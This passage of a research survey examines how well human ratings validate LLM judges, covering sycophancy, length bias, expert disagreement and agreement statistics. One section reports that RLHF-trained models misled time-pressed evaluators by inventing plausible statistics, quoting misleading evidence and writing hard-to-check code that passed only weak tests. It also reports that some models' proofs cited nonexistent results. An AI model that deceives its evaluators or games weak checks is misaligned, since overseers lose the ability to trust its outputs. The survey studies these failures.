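The researchers then tested people directly with 266 common misconceptions. A user stated each misconception, and five crowdworkers without internet access chose between a reply that agreed persuasively and one that explained why it was wrong. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The raters had not stated the misconceptions themselves and had no belief of their own to defend, so their mistakes are better evidence that false answers can be persuasive than that people enjoy agreement.

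However, agreeing with a user is often right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated claims by whether they were valid. An LLM judge graded replies from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which collected choices from people in five countries. The table shows how often the preferred reply was more agreeable than the other, minus how often it was less agreeable.

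| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement in HH-RLHF, the data that Sharma and colleagues used, is for agreement with valid claims, though the gap in favour of agreement was also +14.7 for contested moral claims. The bias looks worse in Chatbot Arena, where voters judge replies to their own messages and favoured agreement most when their moral claims were invalid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support a general human preference for flattery. Their evidence depends on an LLM judge that they validated by its agreement with human judgments, mostly their own. It matched the majority of three authors on 92% of 299 examples.

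### Style over substance

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, planted errors in answers, so they knew which answers were wrong. They had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, then edited them by hand. The versions were about 50 or 100 words long and were correct, factually wrong to varying degrees, or full of a language learner's mistakes. One answer about stress with major factual errors recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day.

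GPT-4, Claude-1 and the 377 crowdworkers compared the versions in 5,280 pairs, counting both orders of each pair. Twenty "experts" judged a sample of 200 pairs. They had master's degrees from English-speaking countries but no special knowledge of the questions.

Wu and Aji reported the results as Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, where the gap between two ratings implies an expected score. The table gives the expected score of a full-length correct answer against four other versions, counting a tie as half a win. A score of 50% means no preference.

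| Correct answer against | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct answer half as long | 67% | 68% | 90% | 82% |
| Several minor factual errors | 58% | 69% | 83% | 69% |
| Several major factual errors | 59% | 83% | 97% | 88% |
| Grammatical errors | 61% | 58% | 98% | 92% |

Crowdworkers penalised a short correct answer more than a long answer with major factual errors. Random votes from careless raters would pull every figure towards 50% without changing the order of the figures, so carelessness alone doesn't explain this result. The preference for longer answers is harder to call a mistake, since the evaluation criteria included level of detail.

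GPT-4 detected the planted errors far more reliably than crowdworkers did, yet its kappa with the crowdworkers was only 0.11. It would have looked like a poor judge if it had been evaluated by that agreement alone. But GPT-4 also had a marked bias of its own, rating correct answers with bad grammar below fluent answers with major factual errors.

### Which biases judges inherit

LLM judges "inherit" human biases only if they learned them from human labels. A shared preference is not enough to show inheritance, because a judge and a person who both prefer long answers may have developed that preference independently.

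Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. This reward model, trained partly on the HH-RLHF labels, scored the persuasive false reply above a correction without an explanation for 95% of the misconceptions. When the correction included an explanation, the false reply usually scored lower, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored higher 45% of the time.

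This result is consistent with the reward model inheriting the bias from human raters, but it exaggerates how often the problem would arise in ordinary use. The researchers generated 4,096 versions of each false reply and kept the one that a similar reward model scored highest. The bare correction also gave no details, so the 95% partly reflects a preference for more detailed answers. When they trained Claude 2 against this reward model, some forms of sycophancy increased, but sycophancy was already present before this training.

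*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people and with the models' training data. The researchers rewrote answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. The researchers then tested four reward models trained on Skywork, a large collection of preference data, and three prompted judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

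The reward models seem to have learned their preference for lists from the training data. When only one answer in a Skywork pair used lists, that answer won 65.5% of the time, and the reward models favoured lists about as often as the people in the experiment did. Jargon had only a slight advantage in the training data, winning 54.4% of the time, but the reward models' choices differed from people's on more than half of the jargon pairs. Across the five features, the strength of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. People slightly disliked these features overall, so the reward models were not simply copying human preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that training magnified small imbalances in the labels.

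They also retrained the reward models with added examples in which the exaggerated answer lost. This lowered the models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points). The retraining shows that labels can change a model's biases, which must be possible if models inherit their biases from people. It does not show that the original biases came from people, and Skywork does not reflect only human opinion, since one of its sources was built to counter known biases in judges.

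The biases of prompted judges are harder to trace to a source because developers rarely disclose all their training data. In the same experiment, prompted judges chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models, which had learned directly from preference labels, chose it slightly less often than people did.

Instructions can also make a judge favour flattery without any human labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had language models turn values such as empathy and social harmony into grading criteria, then trained a small model on the resulting grades. Training with criteria that emphasised these values produced inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more often than training with criteria that played them down. The researchers deliberately picked values likely to have this effect and tested only one model.

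Some human biases do not carry over to LLM judges. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy. People wrote all the comments with AI assistance, but different participants saw different labels about who wrote them. Participants rated fallacious comments 2.40 out of 5 on average when they saw no label and 3.35 when the label said that a human wrote them. The labels had no significant effect on their ratings of sound comments. The same labels barely changed the ratings given by GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

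People distinguished sound arguments from fallacious ones at least as well as these models did, until a label misled them. Without a label, people rated sound comments about 1.4 points higher than fallacious ones. The gap was 1.2 points for Gemini and about 0.7 for each of the other two models.

### Systematic differences between judges and people

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, built a statistical model, called Bridge, to measure where judges depart from people:

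$$Z^l = \beta Z^h + \gamma^\top X$$

Here $Z^h$ is an underlying score for how much people like an answer, $Z^l$ is the judge's corresponding score, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the judge's score follows the human one. $X$ lists features of the answer, such as its length, and $\gamma$ gives each feature a weight. The weight is positive if the judge favors the feature more than people do and negative if it favors the feature less. If both favor it equally, the weight is zero, even if the preference is unreasonable. Bridge can therefore detect differences between people and judges but not biases they share, and it doesn't show which side is right.

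The researchers applied Bridge to six judges, using 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena and about 2,780 rated answers from BigGen Bench, a set of tasks with detailed scoring guides. Every judge gave less credit for length than people did on both datasets. On Chatbot Arena, the weight for length ranged from −0.54 for GPT-4.1 to −2.05 for the smaller GPT-4.1-nano. The judges also gave less credit for creativity and more for bold text. None of these differences was statistically significant on technical questions alone, but there were fewer of these questions, so real differences may have gone undetected.

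Other studies found the opposite for length. GPT-4 penalised short answers more than people did in Wu and Aji's experiment, and *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 favoured longer and more formal comments than people did on an academic forum. These results can all be true, because a judge may like long answers less than Chatbot Arena's voters do but more than academics do. Maia Polo and colleagues also didn't change the length of the answers they studied, so longer answers may have differed in other ways that people liked.

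The six judges departed from human ratings in similar ways. Maia Polo and colleagues conjecture that the judges inherited these biases from similar training data and methods. The judges cannot have learned them by copying the people in the comparison, because Bridge measures only departures from those people's ratings.

Some biases seem specific to LLM judges. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists several, including favouring an answer because of its position or because the judge wrote it. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4's verdicts often changed with the order of the answers. Both of Wu and Aji's LLM judges leaned towards the first answer, whereas their experts leaned towards the second. GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did, according to *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*. *AI-AI Bias* (2024)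 reports that language models favour text by language models. Its human raters, who didn't know who had written each text, chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones only 28% of the time, though they favoured its abstracts for scientific papers.

Comparison with human ratings is useful for finding biases of this sort, because they make the judge disagree with people.

### Better instructions and better raters

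One objection to these experiments is that they mostly tested untrained crowdworkers, often with loose instructions. Hosking and colleagues expect that training raters, paying them well, giving them precise instructions with examples, and pooling their ratings carefully would reduce the errors.

In Hosking and colleagues' study, raters who checked a text for specific errors before scoring it gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely. But they still missed many factual errors, even though they had definitions and were allowed to look things up. They marked factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary texts, while the researchers found them in 20.3%.

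Wu and Aji asked GPT-4 and crowdworkers for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. This helped GPT-4. When it gave a single overall verdict, it rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones (1206 to 1096), but when it judged accuracy alone, it rated the short correct answers higher (1158 to 993). Even when judging accuracy alone, crowdworkers rated short correct answers only slightly above short answers with major errors (963 to 955).

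Changing the raters helped more. Wu and Aji's experts had the same instructions as the crowdworkers but were much harsher on major factual errors. They also spent about two minutes on each comparison, so extra care may have mattered as much as education. Wu and Aji selected the experts rather than training them, so the result is weak evidence of how much training would improve an ordinary rater.

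Nahar and colleagues gave every participant a short introduction to logical fallacies, but misleading labels about authorship still swayed them. Participants judged fallacies more leniently when they thought a human had written them. Hiding the author's identity would remove this bias without any training.

How researchers collect preferences may also affect how often raters favor replies that agree with the user. When one reply agreed with the user more than the other, people chose it about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but only 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think Community Alignment's focus on values may have led people to judge replies differently, and recommend recruiting more representative raters. The datasets also contain different questions and answers, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the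 raters or their instructions.

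## Experiments on tasks that evaluators cannot reliably check

The crowdworkers who missed factual errors in Hosking and colleagues' study could have looked the facts up. On other tasks, evaluators cannot check the work reliably even when they try hard. They may have too little time, like a programmer with ten minutes to review a complicated program, or too little expertise, like a historian grading an answer about organic chemistry. They may lack information, like the observers in Christiano and colleagues' vault example, who saw only what the camera showed. The work may also be too difficult for any expert to judge.

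To measure how often evaluators err, researchers need to know the right answers, which is difficult when no expert can check the work. Most experiments therefore use tasks with known answers and limit the evaluators' time, expertise or information.

### RLHF and evaluators with little time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers harder to catch. They distinguished three rewards. The oracle reward records whether an output is correct. The human reward records whether a person, usually under time pressure, thinks it is correct. The training reward is an automatic stand-in for the human reward, such as a reward model. If the training reward misses the same errors that people miss, RLHF can raise human approval without raising correctness.

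The experiment had a reading task and a programming task. The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argued for its choice. The programming task used APPS, a set of coding problems with an average of 34 tests each. The researchers counted a program as correct only if it passed every test.

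The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on the reading task twice, once with a task-specific reward model that predicted people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and once with a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they trained DeepSeek-Coder 7B, but they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests.

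Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to judge the answer to each reading question and could see the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Together, the two groups judged outputs for 250 questions in each dataset. They didn't know whether the model had been trained with RLHF, and they were paid more for correct verdicts.

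| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | False positive rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three versions. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

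With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as a rejection, which would have added some errors on correct answers. This can't explain the rise in false positives, because a "not sure" on a wrong answer did not count as accepting it.

The effect was spread across most evaluators. Error rates rose for 71% of them with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming, although the programming result came from only ten evaluators and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Evaluators did not try less hard. They used the full three minutes on reading questions and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540).

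#### How the wrong answers persuaded

In the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model might start by defending one answer and finish by defending the other. After RLHF, it defended one answer throughout, invented plausible statistics, and picked out real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer.

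In the programming task, evaluators often began by looking for familiar mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list. The model made fewer of these after RLHF. Its wrong programs were also harder to follow, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One program passed all four tests an evaluator wrote, and the evaluator was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the tests in APPS.

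When Wen and colleagues trained models on the oracle reward instead, correctness improved and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flaws in the training reward caused most of the effect.

The programming reward made such an outcome likely. A program that passed two easy tests and failed all the others got full marks, so training favoured errors that a person who writes two or three easy tests will miss. The researchers defend this reward as a realistic stand-in for people. Its correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between evaluators and 0.49 between the full set of tests and the verdicts. They did not test how the results would change if evaluators had more time or were more capable, and both models were small even by 2024 standards.

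### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found more serious problems in the experiment's code. During training, the code cut the reading passages to fewer than 500 tokens. The critics used GPT-4o to compare the cut passages with the originals, and it classified 86–88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to determine the answer. Neither reward model received the passage as input, so neither could distinguish a true argument from one that only sounded good. When the critics ran the original code, the model learned to pick the same letter about 98% of the time.

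They then repeated the training with the general reward, using the newer Llama 3.1, whole passages and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but went back to incomplete passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text seems to explain most of the original model's failure to learn.

Chandna and colleagues reran only this version and did not repeat the human evaluations. They also found that the code cut off roughly 30% of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They agree that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, but question whether this experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

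In a reply included in the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say that many developers cut long inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. That is a reasonable situation to study, but the reward model had no access to the passage, which the human evaluators could see but had limited time to check. The original paper did not mention this difference and presented its methods as standard practice.

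The critique considerably weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, but it weakens the evidence about human evaluators much less. Whatever led the model to write as it did, evaluators who could read the passage accepted about two thirds of its wrong answers. Even before RLHF, evaluators misjudged between 31% and 43% of outputs.

### Experts and non-experts on GPQA

GPQA, which Rein and colleagues released in 2023, tests the effect of expertise. Its four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry were written so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, experts with PhD-level training answered 65% correctly, while skilled non-experts answered 34% correctly even with web access, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

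Choosing the right option out of four is a simple form of grading, so these figures show how useful each group's labels would be for validating a judge. A perfect judge would agree with the non-experts' choices 34% of the time, and a judge that guessed would agree 25%. If people's wrong choices were spread evenly over the three wrong options and were independent of the judge's, ten extra percentage points of judge accuracy would add only 1.2 points of agreement with the non-experts, compared with 5.3 points with the experts.

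Models have since scored higher than the experts. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark scores, lists 96.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which the research organisation Epoch AI tested in October 2026. The comparison is rough because that score is for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, while the human figures are for the wider set. On the same assumptions as before, a judge with 96% accuracy on the wider set would agree with the experts only about 63% of the time.

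### How often specialists disagree

Researchers usually hire specialists to grade advanced work, but specialists disagree too. If an item has one correct verdict and two graders give different verdicts, at least one of them is wrong. The graders' average error rate is therefore at least half their disagreement rate, and it is higher if both are sometimes wrong on the same item.

#### Proofs

For *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade research-level proofs by language models on a scale from 0 to 3. Each problem's author did the main grading. Other mathematicians also graded the proofs for 18 of the problems, giving 144 comparisons between graders. The two scores matched exactly in 56.2% of comparisons (kappa 0.40) and were within one point in 89.6%. If every proof has one correct score, at least 22% of the compared scores were wrong.

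Graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether a proof reached the correct final result, but only 66.7% of the time on whether its logic was faulty. Some of the people who did the second grading marked a proof wrong because they were unaware of a theorem it cited. Schmitt and colleagues expect the people who wrote the problems to make this mistake less often. Still, a professional mathematician can evidently lack the expertise to grade a proof in a neighbouring field.

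The proofs were hard to grade partly because they contained few mistakes. A model often added a single false claim that made the problem much easier and presented it as a well-known result. Different models sometimes made the same false claim independently. A grader who compared their proofs, or an LLM judge prone to the same error, could take this agreement as evidence that the claim was true.

In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) used easier material, at the level of advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses, and had it graded more carefully. Their 48 graders all had PhD-level training and spent more than 1,000 hours on about 1,300 proofs, each working within their own field. Two people graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest LLM judge in the study, passed 38% of the proofs that these experts failed.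 The researchers acknowledge that the experts may have failed some valid but unusual proofs, though this seems unlikely to explain most of such a large gap.

When an LLM judge and a human grader disagree about a proof, the human is not always right. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a panel of LLM judges disagreed with the human grader on 121 of 1,000 proofs. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, regraded 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing either verdict. It agreed with the human on 22 and with the judges on 18. GPT-5.5 may share errors with the other models, and the researchers treat the result only as a sign that most disputes were not clear-cut mistakes by the judges. But if GPT-5.5 was right, the judges and the human were about equally accurate on those 40 proofs. An agreement test would count all 121 disputes against the judges.

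#### Code

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four programmers who maintain open-source projects reviewed proposed code changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, included 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those 47.

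The 32% rejection rate is not an error rate, because accepting a change is partly a matter of taste, a project's standards can shift, and the maintainers lacked some of their usual automatic checks. They rated about 85% of the human-written changes as at least four fifths of the way to being acceptable. With 47 changes, the true acceptance rate could be more than ten percentage points higher or lower. Still, a judge that perfectly reproduced the projects' original decisions would have agreed with these maintainers on only about two thirds of the human-written changes.

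METR used the 68% as a baseline to adjust the results for the AI-written changes. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. Their reasons included poor style, damage to other parts of the code, and failure to fix the original problem.

Reviewers in ordinary jobs may have even less time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that told its programmers to double their output with AI. The share of code changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The acceptance rate stayed stable, but the researchers warn that this is weak evidence about quality because the review process had changed.

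#### Science, medicine and insurance

In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), experts graded answers to scientific questions and agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.48. Two LLM judges agreed with the experts more closely, at average kappas of 0.59 and 0.55. The researchers conclude only that the judges matched a noisy panel, not that they were better than the experts. They had also set in advance a minimum consistency that the experts' labels had to reach before they could call a judge adequate, and the labels fell short.

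*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) also reports disagreement among experts, with a kappa of 0.54 between human graders across all the qualities they scored. The researchers suggest that some of these qualities are ambiguous or subjective. If so, two graders, or a grader and an LLM judge, can disagree without either being wrong.

Medical evidence is more limited. In *MATRI* (2026), three maternal-health experts graded 59 answers from a health assistant, but only 43 had more than one grader. The experts' correctness scores differed from each other by an average of 0.27 points, and an LLM judge's scores differed from the experts' by 0.29. However, the judge's chance-corrected agreement with the experts was lower than the experts' agreement with each other. If most answers get similar scores, average differences can be small even when a judge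 is poor at telling better answers from worse ones.

Experts sometimes agree closely on specialist work. In *InsClaimBench* (2026), two pairs of insurance-claims experts made yes-or-no judgements independently, and each pair agreed about 91% of the time, with kappas of 0.82 and 0.81. By the lower limit given earlier, their average error rate could be as low as 4–5%. Labels this consistent could be a useful test of a judge, unless the experts shared a mistaken view of the rules.

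### At the edge of what experts can check

The First Proof project comes closest to testing work beyond any expert's ability. It gives AI systems unpublished problems from mathematicians' own research. Its first round, in February 2026, had no formal grading, and mathematicians discussed the solutions on a message board. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, the organisers found some of these solutions nearly impossible to check.

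For the second round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026) recruited 30 referees, three for each of ten problems. Two or three referees graded each of the 39 solutions, which were limited to 12 pages. The referees judged that at least one AI system had solved seven of the problems, needing at most minor corrections. They also noticed that solutions tended to be meticulous about routine steps and vague about the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. A grader who judged a proof by its general level of care would easily be misled.

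The second round suggests that work that looks impossible to check may only need more time and the right specialists. However, it doesn't show how often the referees were wrong, because their verdicts were the standard of correctness.

Another approach is to let graders abstain. *IMProofBench* let graders answer "not sure" to individual questions about a proof. Graders for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) could decline to grade a proof if they lacked the expertise or found it too convoluted, and they flagged fewer than 3% of proofs as uncertain. Abstaining keeps guesses out of the labels, but it also removes the items on which a judge's ability is hardest to establish. It does not help when graders are confident but wrong, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators sometimes were.

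### Validating a judge on these labels

The agreement formula for independent errors shows what would happen if someone validated an LLM judge against the verdicts of Wen and colleagues' evaluators, which the study itself did not do.

| Evaluators' verdicts on | A perfect judge's agreement | Change in agreement from ten more points of judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Programs, before RLHF | 68.7% | +3.7 points |
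| Programs, after RLHF | 54.3% | +0.9 |
| Reading (general reward), before RLHF | 59.2% | +1.8 |
| Reading (general reward), after RLHF | 51.8% | +0.4 |
| Reading (task-specific reward), before RLHF | 57.1% | +1.4 |
| Reading (task-specific reward), after RLHF | 41.5% | −1.7 |

In the last row, a more accurate judge would agree with the evaluators less often. Adding evaluators would not help, because a majority of five would be right only 34% of the time if they erred independently and every question were equally hard. A judge that also accepted invented statistics would share the evaluators' errors, and so agree with them more often than the formula predicts.

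The remedy depends on what the evaluators lacked. With more time, Wen and colleagues' evaluators might have checked a quotation against the passage, but Schmitt and colleagues' second set of graders would not have learned of a theorem they had never heard of unless they thought to search for it. When experts disagree because a question is partly subjective, more time or expertise will not produce a single correct label.

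Evidence that evaluators are reliable can also go out of date. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the same group of students had an error rate of 31% on one model's programs and 46% on another's, with the same problems and time limit. A developer would therefore need to check the accuracy of human labels again for each new model before using them to validate a judge.

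## Reanalyses of ratings where people disagree

Wen and colleagues could count their evaluators' mistakes because every question had a right answer. LLM judges also grade qualities that depend on people's reactions, such as whether a joke is funny, an apology sounds sincere or a summary reads smoothly. The case for testing a judge by its agreement with people is strongest for these qualities. If a publisher wants to know whether readers find an article dull, it needs to measure the readers' opinions, so a judge that disagrees with them is wrong.

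People can also disagree about such qualities without anyone being mistaken. If one reader finds a summary too terse and another finds it pleasantly short, both may be reporting their reactions accurately. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, argue that variation in ratings is sometimes "a feature rather than a bug". They expect more such variation when people rate readability than when they decide whether one sentence follows from another. Usefulness is a mixed case because a reader knows whether an explanation was easy to follow but may not notice that it is false.

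This defence justifies using people's opinions as the target, but it does not settle how to score a judge when people disagree. Researchers usually combine the ratings into one label and treat it as correct. Several teams have reanalysed the individual ratings to see how this affects the results.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Many of these studies measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

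Here $D_o$ is the average difference between two ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average difference between two ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset. For categories such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable", the difference is 0 if the ratings match and 1 if they don't. On an ordered scale, such as 1 to 5, larger differences count more. Alpha is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when two ratings of the same item differ as much as two random ratings, and negative when they differ more.

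In the earlier example of a judge and a person who agreed on 90 of 100 answers, $D_o$ is 0.10 and $D_e$ is about 0.32, so alpha is about 0.69, the same as Cohen's kappa. Alpha depends heavily on which items a researcher includes. If the researcher includes only items that raters scored differently, alpha can be zero or lower, even if the raters were careful.

Elangovan and colleagues point out that alpha measures reliability only if the raters are interchangeable, and people and language models are not. People's careless mistakes vary from one attempt to the next, which lowers alpha, while models tend to repeat their mistakes. On one dataset, Claude 3 Sonnet's repeated verdicts agreed with each other at 0.96, but its majority verdict agreed with the human majority at only 0.72.

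### What a pooled label hides

If three people rate one summary 4, 4 and 4, and another 2, 4 and 5, the median is 4 for both. Scoring a judge against the median penalizes it equally for giving either summary a 2, even though one rater also gave the second summary a 2.

Elangovan and colleagues split several datasets by how much people agreed on each item. One was MNLI, in which five people decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The table shows alpha for one part of MNLI.

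| Human labels | Share of items | People with each other | Claude 3 Sonnet with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, Sonnet seems to agree with people slightly more than they agree with each other. It agrees with them less than they do with each other on the clear items, but much more on the disputed ones. The researchers found the same pattern in ratings of summaries and in the votes that Zheng and colleagues collected. They concluded that judges seem to match the human majority largely because the data contain so many disputed items, and recommended reporting results separately for each level of agreement.

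Sonnet's lead on the disputed items is misleading because one column compares individuals with each other, while the other compares Sonnet with the majority, which is easier to match. Where four of five people agree, 80% of individual labels match the majority by definition. Sonnet matched the majority on 78% of those items, so on the same measure it trails individual people by two percentage points instead of leading by 0.27.

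### Questions with more than one reasonable answer

Information can also be lost before anyone pools the ratings, because many rating forms make people choose one answer even when they think two are reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compare this forced choice with a "response set", in which raters select every answer they consider reasonable.

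Forcing people to choose one answer can rank the worse judge first. Suppose people label 100 comments as toxic or not toxic. Sixty comments are clear. On the other 40, everyone considers both answers reasonable but chooses "not toxic" if they have to pick one. Judge A's assessments match people's on all 100 comments, but it labels a comment "toxic" when both answers are reasonable. Judge B gets 20 of the clear comments wrong and labels the other 40 "not toxic". Judge A agrees with the forced choices on 60 comments and Judge B agrees on 80. If people could select both answers, all 100 of Judge A's verdicts would be acceptable, compared with 80 of Judge B's.

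Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone are not enough to determine which answers raters find reasonable, even if raters make no errors, unless the form has an option for every combination of answers. For a yes-or-no question, adding a "maybe" option would be enough if raters always chose it when both answers seemed reasonable. In their simulations, one rating per item on a complete form was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on an incomplete one. How raters chose between reasonable answers also affected the choice of judge more than their random errors did.

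The researchers then compared five judges on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Raters had to choose a single label, so the researchers had to assume a probability, $\beta$, that someone who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". They measured how often each judge would make the same decision as people about whether to filter out a comment.

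Claude 3.5 Sonnet always ranked first on agreement with the majority. It was the best choice if $\beta$ was 0.2 or less, but at a $\beta$ of 0.3 it made the same filtering decision as people on 55% of comments, compared with 84% for Mistral Small. A measure based on response sets also sometimes ranked the wrong judge first. At a $\beta$ of 0, Mistral Small ranked first on that measure but matched people's decisions on only 6% of comments, compared with 61% for Sonnet. The best judge therefore depends on $\beta$, which is not in the dataset because nobody asked the raters which other answers they would have accepted.

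### The alternative annotator test

Some researchers avoid pooled labels by comparing a judge with each member of a human panel. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents such a test for deciding whether a judge can replace a human rater. At least three people rate a sample of items, usually 50 to 100. The researchers set aside one person's ratings and check, item by item, whether that person or the judge comes closer to the other people's ratings. They repeat this for each person and correct for multiple comparisons. The judge passes if it is an acceptable substitute for at least half of the people.

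Because a judge is much cheaper than a person, the test lets it pass even if it matches the rest of the panel slightly less well than a person does. The recommended margin is 0.2 (20 percentage points) for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. Suppose that, over 100 items, the judge comes closer to the rest of the panel on 12, an expert comes closer on 20, and they tie on 68. The judge does at least as well as the expert on 80% of the items, and the expert does at least as well as the judge on 88%. This 8-point gap is far enough below the 20-point margin to be statistically significant, so the judge is an acceptable substitute for that expert. With the 10-point margin for crowdworkers, the same gap would be too large to pass.

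Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. At least one model passed on eight datasets with plain instructions, and on a ninth, SummEval, when the prompt included examples. No model passed on the votes from Zheng and colleagues' study, where GPT-4 had agreed with people 85% of the time, excluding ties. That sample had only 120 comparisons, with about two votes on each.

A weak judge can pass if it has learned which score people usually give. In SummEval, 89% of the human scores for consistency (whether a summary is faithful to its source) were 5 out of 5. Mistral 7B was the only model that gave 5 about as often, and it passed for consistency with a much higher score than the other models. Across all four of SummEval's qualities, Mistral 7B's scores correlated with people's at only 0.12. The researchers suggest giving rare scores more weight when the ratings are this lopsided.

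They also prove that a judge with the best possible score always predicts the majority vote or, for numerical ratings, the mean. This is a sensible ideal for predicting the panel's shared opinion, but not if the majority may be wrong about a fact.

#### A version for larger pools of raters

The original test requires the same people to rate every item, which is unusual in large datasets. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *AltRA-Test*. Their test draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the judge's and recalculates alpha. A judge passes if the replacement raises disagreement by no more than about 10%, after allowing for sampling error. They tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairings when prompted to reason step by step, and in 95 when each judge used its best prompt.

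In one of the datasets, CIFAR-10H, the correct answers are known independently of the human ratings. People sorted its pictures into ten categories with 94% accuracy. Of the nine combinations of a model and a prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed the agreement test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Agreement therefore worked well as a test of accuracy here, as expected in theory when nearly all the human labels are correct.

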